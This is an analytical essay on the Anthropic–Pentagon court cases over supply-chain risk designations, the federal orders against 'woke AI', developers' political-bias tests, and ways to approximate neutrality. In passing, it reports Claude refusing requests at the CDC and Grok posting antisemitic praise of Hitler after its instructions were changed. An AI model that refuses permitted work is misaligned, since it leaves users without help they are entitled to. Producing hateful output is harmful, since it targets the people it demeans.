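In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations. She made it permanent in her final judgment on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond first. She also found that the designation exceeded the statute and wasn't supported by the evidence. Michael had emailed Amodei "we are very close here" about their draft contract on 4 March, a day after the department formally declared Anthropic a threat.

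Lin did not decide whether a developer should be able to forbid lawful uses of its model. She wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. Under her reasoning, Anthropic would have had little to complain about if the department had simply let the contract end because the company would not accept "all lawful uses".

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of managing military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

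| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the statute require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

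The statutes' different wording explains much of the split. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, adds that the majority in Washington resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second statute also required malicious intent.

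But the courts also read the same events differently. In 2025 Claude refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The D.C. Circuit majority treated refusals as evidence that the model might fail the military. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that the rulings also conflict over free speech, since the D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and its designation.

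At the hearing in May, Neomi Rao, a judge in the majority, had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. Unpredictability therefore cannot explain why the department singled out Anthropic, but Anthropic's refusal of the contract term could.

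The D.C. Circuit's decision makes it more costly for developers to set limits stricter than the law, though the court did not rule that lawfulness should be the only limit. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the department may treat a supplier's restrictions on its models as a supply-chain risk even if the supplier means no harm. A developer can still set such limits, but it may lose its defence business, including sales to other military contractors.

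On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The latest reports, from late November, show no decision, so both rulings appear to have remained in force at the start of December 2026. The California injunction blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts. A spokesperson said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

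### A party that helps make the law

The Pentagon can change some of the rules that govern it, while a landlord who wants his agent to follow every lawful instruction cannot change the housing code. No federal statute generally bans fully autonomous weapons. The main American rules on them are in a Pentagon directive, last revised in January 2023, that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon can rewrite that directive without a vote in Congress, and its own lawyers are usually the first to decide what "appropriate" means.

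The executive branch has less control over surveillance law, because Congress writes the statutes and courts can review what agencies do. But government lawyers interpret those statutes first, sometimes in secret. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the people who sued could not show that the government was about to intercept their communications. So even a rule that people can challenge in theory can be very hard to challenge when those affected don't know about it.

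Step 3 of the argument from neutral ground assumes that none of the parties chose the law for AI. That assumption fails here because the Pentagon wrote some of the rules it was invoking and could loosen them after signing the contract. If it did, "all lawful uses" would permit more than when Anthropic agreed to it. The parties could avoid this by referring to the law as it stood on the day they signed, as OpenAI said its agreement did for the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. That would prevent one party from changing the terms later, but the Pentagon would still have written some of the original rules.

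The Pentagon can reasonably answer that every government helps make the law it lives under, and that in a democracy voters can replace the government. The alternative was to let Anthropic decide, and the company had its own interests and did not answer to voters. But this argument is stronger for acts of Congress than for a directive that one department can issue alone.

### How both sides do on the tests

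Nobody seems to have asked Hegseth whether he would want a Democratic administration to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Trump's record offers a hint. In April 2024, while Joe Biden was president, Trump urged Republicans in Congress to "kill" the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, one of the main US surveillance laws. He said officials had used it illegally to spy on his campaign, so his complaint was not about lawful surveillance itself. Still, he did not think legal limits were enough to protect him from officials he distrusted, and Anthropic has a similar worry about surveillance.

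The government did worse at accepting the law when the result was unwelcome. Its officials wanted lawfulness to be the only limit on Claude, but they were careless about the legal limits on their own conduct. The law that permits many military uses of AI also restricts how officials may treat a supplier who refuses. S&P Global reports that at a hearing in March, the government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's post banning contractors from dealing with Anthropic had no legal effect, and that Hegseth's letters to Congress lacked a discussion the statute requires. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that even the D.C. Circuit found that the department had skipped mandatory steps, though the court considered the error harmless.

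Anthropic imposed the two exclusions in 2024, when Biden was president, which is some evidence that it would keep them whichever party held the presidency. But nobody was pressing it to drop them then, so it risked little by keeping them.

In court, Anthropic relied on the constitution and two statutes while denying that lawfulness was enough for Claude. These positions are consistent if law is a minimum, because the government must obey the law and a seller may add conditions. It is less clear whether Anthropic would apply this principle to a developer it disagreed with. If a company opposed to vaccination sold a model to the health department and barred its use in lawful vaccination campaigns, then under Anthropic's reasoning the department would have to accept that condition or find another supplier. Some people who supported Anthropic in February might not accept that.

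### The orders against "woke AI"

In his January memorandum, Hegseth also told the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" that made their answers less truthful. This instruction follows two executive orders, which direct federal agencies but are not acts of Congress.

Executive Order 14179, issued in January 2025, called for AI "free from ideological bias" but did not define the term. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", issued that July, is more specific. It requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

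In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to get basic information from vendors, including the rules for acceptable use, a description of the model and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies could also ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. The guidance relies heavily on disclosure and sets no score that a model must reach to count as neutral.

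Critics object that the order names only one ideology, one held by the order's opponents. The order's description of DEI includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many social scientists regard as subjects for research. A developer that wants federal business therefore has a reason to train its model to handle them cautiously. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, urged the large developers to resist the order, warning that it would encourage them to avoid answers the administration disliked.

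Defenders can point out that the rule itself covers all partisan judgements, and that DEI is only an example. The order responds to real failures, such as the Gemini pictures. It applies to what the government buys and leaves other customers free to choose differently. Defenders can also cite the survey by Westwood and his colleagues, in which members of both parties thought nearly all the models leaned left. If that perception is right, an even-handed rule would mostly require changes in one direction, so one-sided results would not prove that the order was meant to favour one side.

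The order's general rule is good, but using DEI as the example is bad because it leads officials and vendors to look for those violations first. If a Democratic president kept the text but replaced "DEI" with "Christian nationalism", many of the order's supporters would call the new version partisan, although the general rule would be the same. Without the example, that rule might survive a change of government.

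A case soon arose in which applying the second order would have been unwelcome to the administration. In July 2025, about two weeks before Trump signed the order, Elon Musk's company xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok, which then praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. In August the advocacy group Public Citizen and others asked the budget office to bar Grok from federal use under the order. In September the government's purchasing agency announced a deal to offer Grok to federal agencies. This doesn't prove selective enforcement, because xAI had apologised and changed the instructions again, and the budget office had not yet issued its guidance. But the government had an early chance to apply the order to a failure unrelated to DEI, and it did not visibly do so.

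### Developers' claims to be even-handed

Developers make similar claims about their own models. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. A month later Anthropic published a test that gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as requests for essays defending and attacking the same policy. A model scores well if it helps equally well with both. Anthropic scored its Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% for even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%, xAI's Grok 4 at 96% and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89%.

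Developers don't hold office, so the first test becomes whether a developer would accept the same method if a rival with opposite politics ran it. Anthropic's method does fairly well because the company released it for others to use, and a rival could add topics or change the grader. OpenAI's estimate for real conversations is harder to check because outsiders don't have the conversations. Both companies mainly used their own models as graders, which could hide a bias the grader shares with the model it judges.

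Anthropic also published a mildly unwelcome result, in which two competitors came out slightly ahead. Musk's handling of Grok is less encouraging. He promotes it as an AI that seeks the truth. In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk publicly called this "objectively false" and said he was working on it. Correcting a false answer is compatible with seeking the truth, but he did not show that the answer was false, so users could reasonably conclude that his own opinion was part of the standard for Grok's answers.

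High scores on such tests are consistent with the survey in which people thought most models leaned left. A model can help both sides equally with their essays and still favour one side when someone asks it a direct question. The developer chooses which of these to measure and can report whichever its model does better on.

### Approximate neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that AI cannot be completely neutral, in the sense of favouring no political viewpoint over another. They say that a moderate answer is itself a political position, and that silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also hard to verify, because nobody can foresee all the consequences of an answer or be sure of a developer's intentions. In addition, developers train models on text and human ratings that contain biases, and a model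 that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer in a particular case.

They follow Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree and describe eight ways to approximate it. The first four in the table apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all the systems that people use.

| Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | Users get no help |
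| Avoidance | Give related facts without answering | Users may be confused |
| Reasonable pluralism | Present every reasonable view | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Answer, and label the answer's bias | The biased answer can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | Answer alike whatever the system knows about the user | Users have less control |
| Reflective neutrality | Give each user a system that shares their bias | Viewpoints do not get impartial treatment |
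| System transparency | Describe the bias of the whole system | The bias remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Have many systems with different views | Users may find it hard to interpret |

Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and how much control it gives the user. None meets all five standards. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on control. They do not rate the two transparency techniques as fair. This matters for the federal guidance because it relies heavily on disclosure, and a vendor could accurately disclose a model's slant and still sell the model to the government.

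These techniques work better for answers than for actions. A chatbot can set out both views when someone asks whether landlords should have to accept housing vouchers. But if a landlord asks an agent to screen out voucher holders, the agent has to help or decline, and either choice favours one side. Declining gives a small advantage to the tenant, who is usually the weaker party, so inaction doesn't always help the stronger side.

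None of the eight techniques relies on enacted law. A developer could combine them with law, using statutes to determine what an agent does and pluralism to guide what it says about politics. The developer would still have to decide which views are reasonable, but a bad decision there would do less damage than one that caused someone to lose their home.

Governments and companies should still try to be neutral, even though perfect neutrality is impossible. For example, Google could stop Gemini from refusing to depict white couples even if it has no standpoint free of all values.

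### Fair standards in partisan hands

A standard may still be a good one even if a speaker who appeals to it fails both tests. The tests show only whether the speaker is committed to the standard, and people often invoke fair rules for selfish reasons. For example, if a football team demands a penalty only when it is losing, that doesn't show that the penalty rule is biased.

The Anthropic litigation contains a good example. In 2024 the Supreme Court sided with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, which had accused a New York regulator appointed by a Democratic governor of pressing insurers to cut ties with it. In ruling for Anthropic, Lin cited that decision to reject the idea that the government can avoid the First Amendment by targeting a critic's business relationships. The NRA and Anthropic each invoked free speech for their own benefit, but the rule that helped the NRA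 against a Democratic official also helped an AI company that a Republican president had called radically left-wing.

This reply is strongest when the person who invokes a rule cannot change it. The landlord is self-interested but cannot change the Texas code. The reply is weaker for the executive orders, because the president who demanded neutrality also chose the example that guides where officials look for bias. It is also weaker for "all lawful uses", to the extent that the Pentagon writes the rules that determine which uses are lawful.

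Even a fairly worded rule would have partisan effects if officials enforced it selectively, checking only left-leaning models for bias. Checking every model would fix this, and the next administration could do so without rewording the rule.

A journalist who wants an AI's help with a lawful exposé of the Pentagon would also benefit from a rule allowing "all lawful uses", so the Pentagon's interest in that rule does not refute the idea of law as the sole limit. The better objections are that surveillance law has gaps that no legislature chose, and that one party to the contract could rewrite some of its limits.
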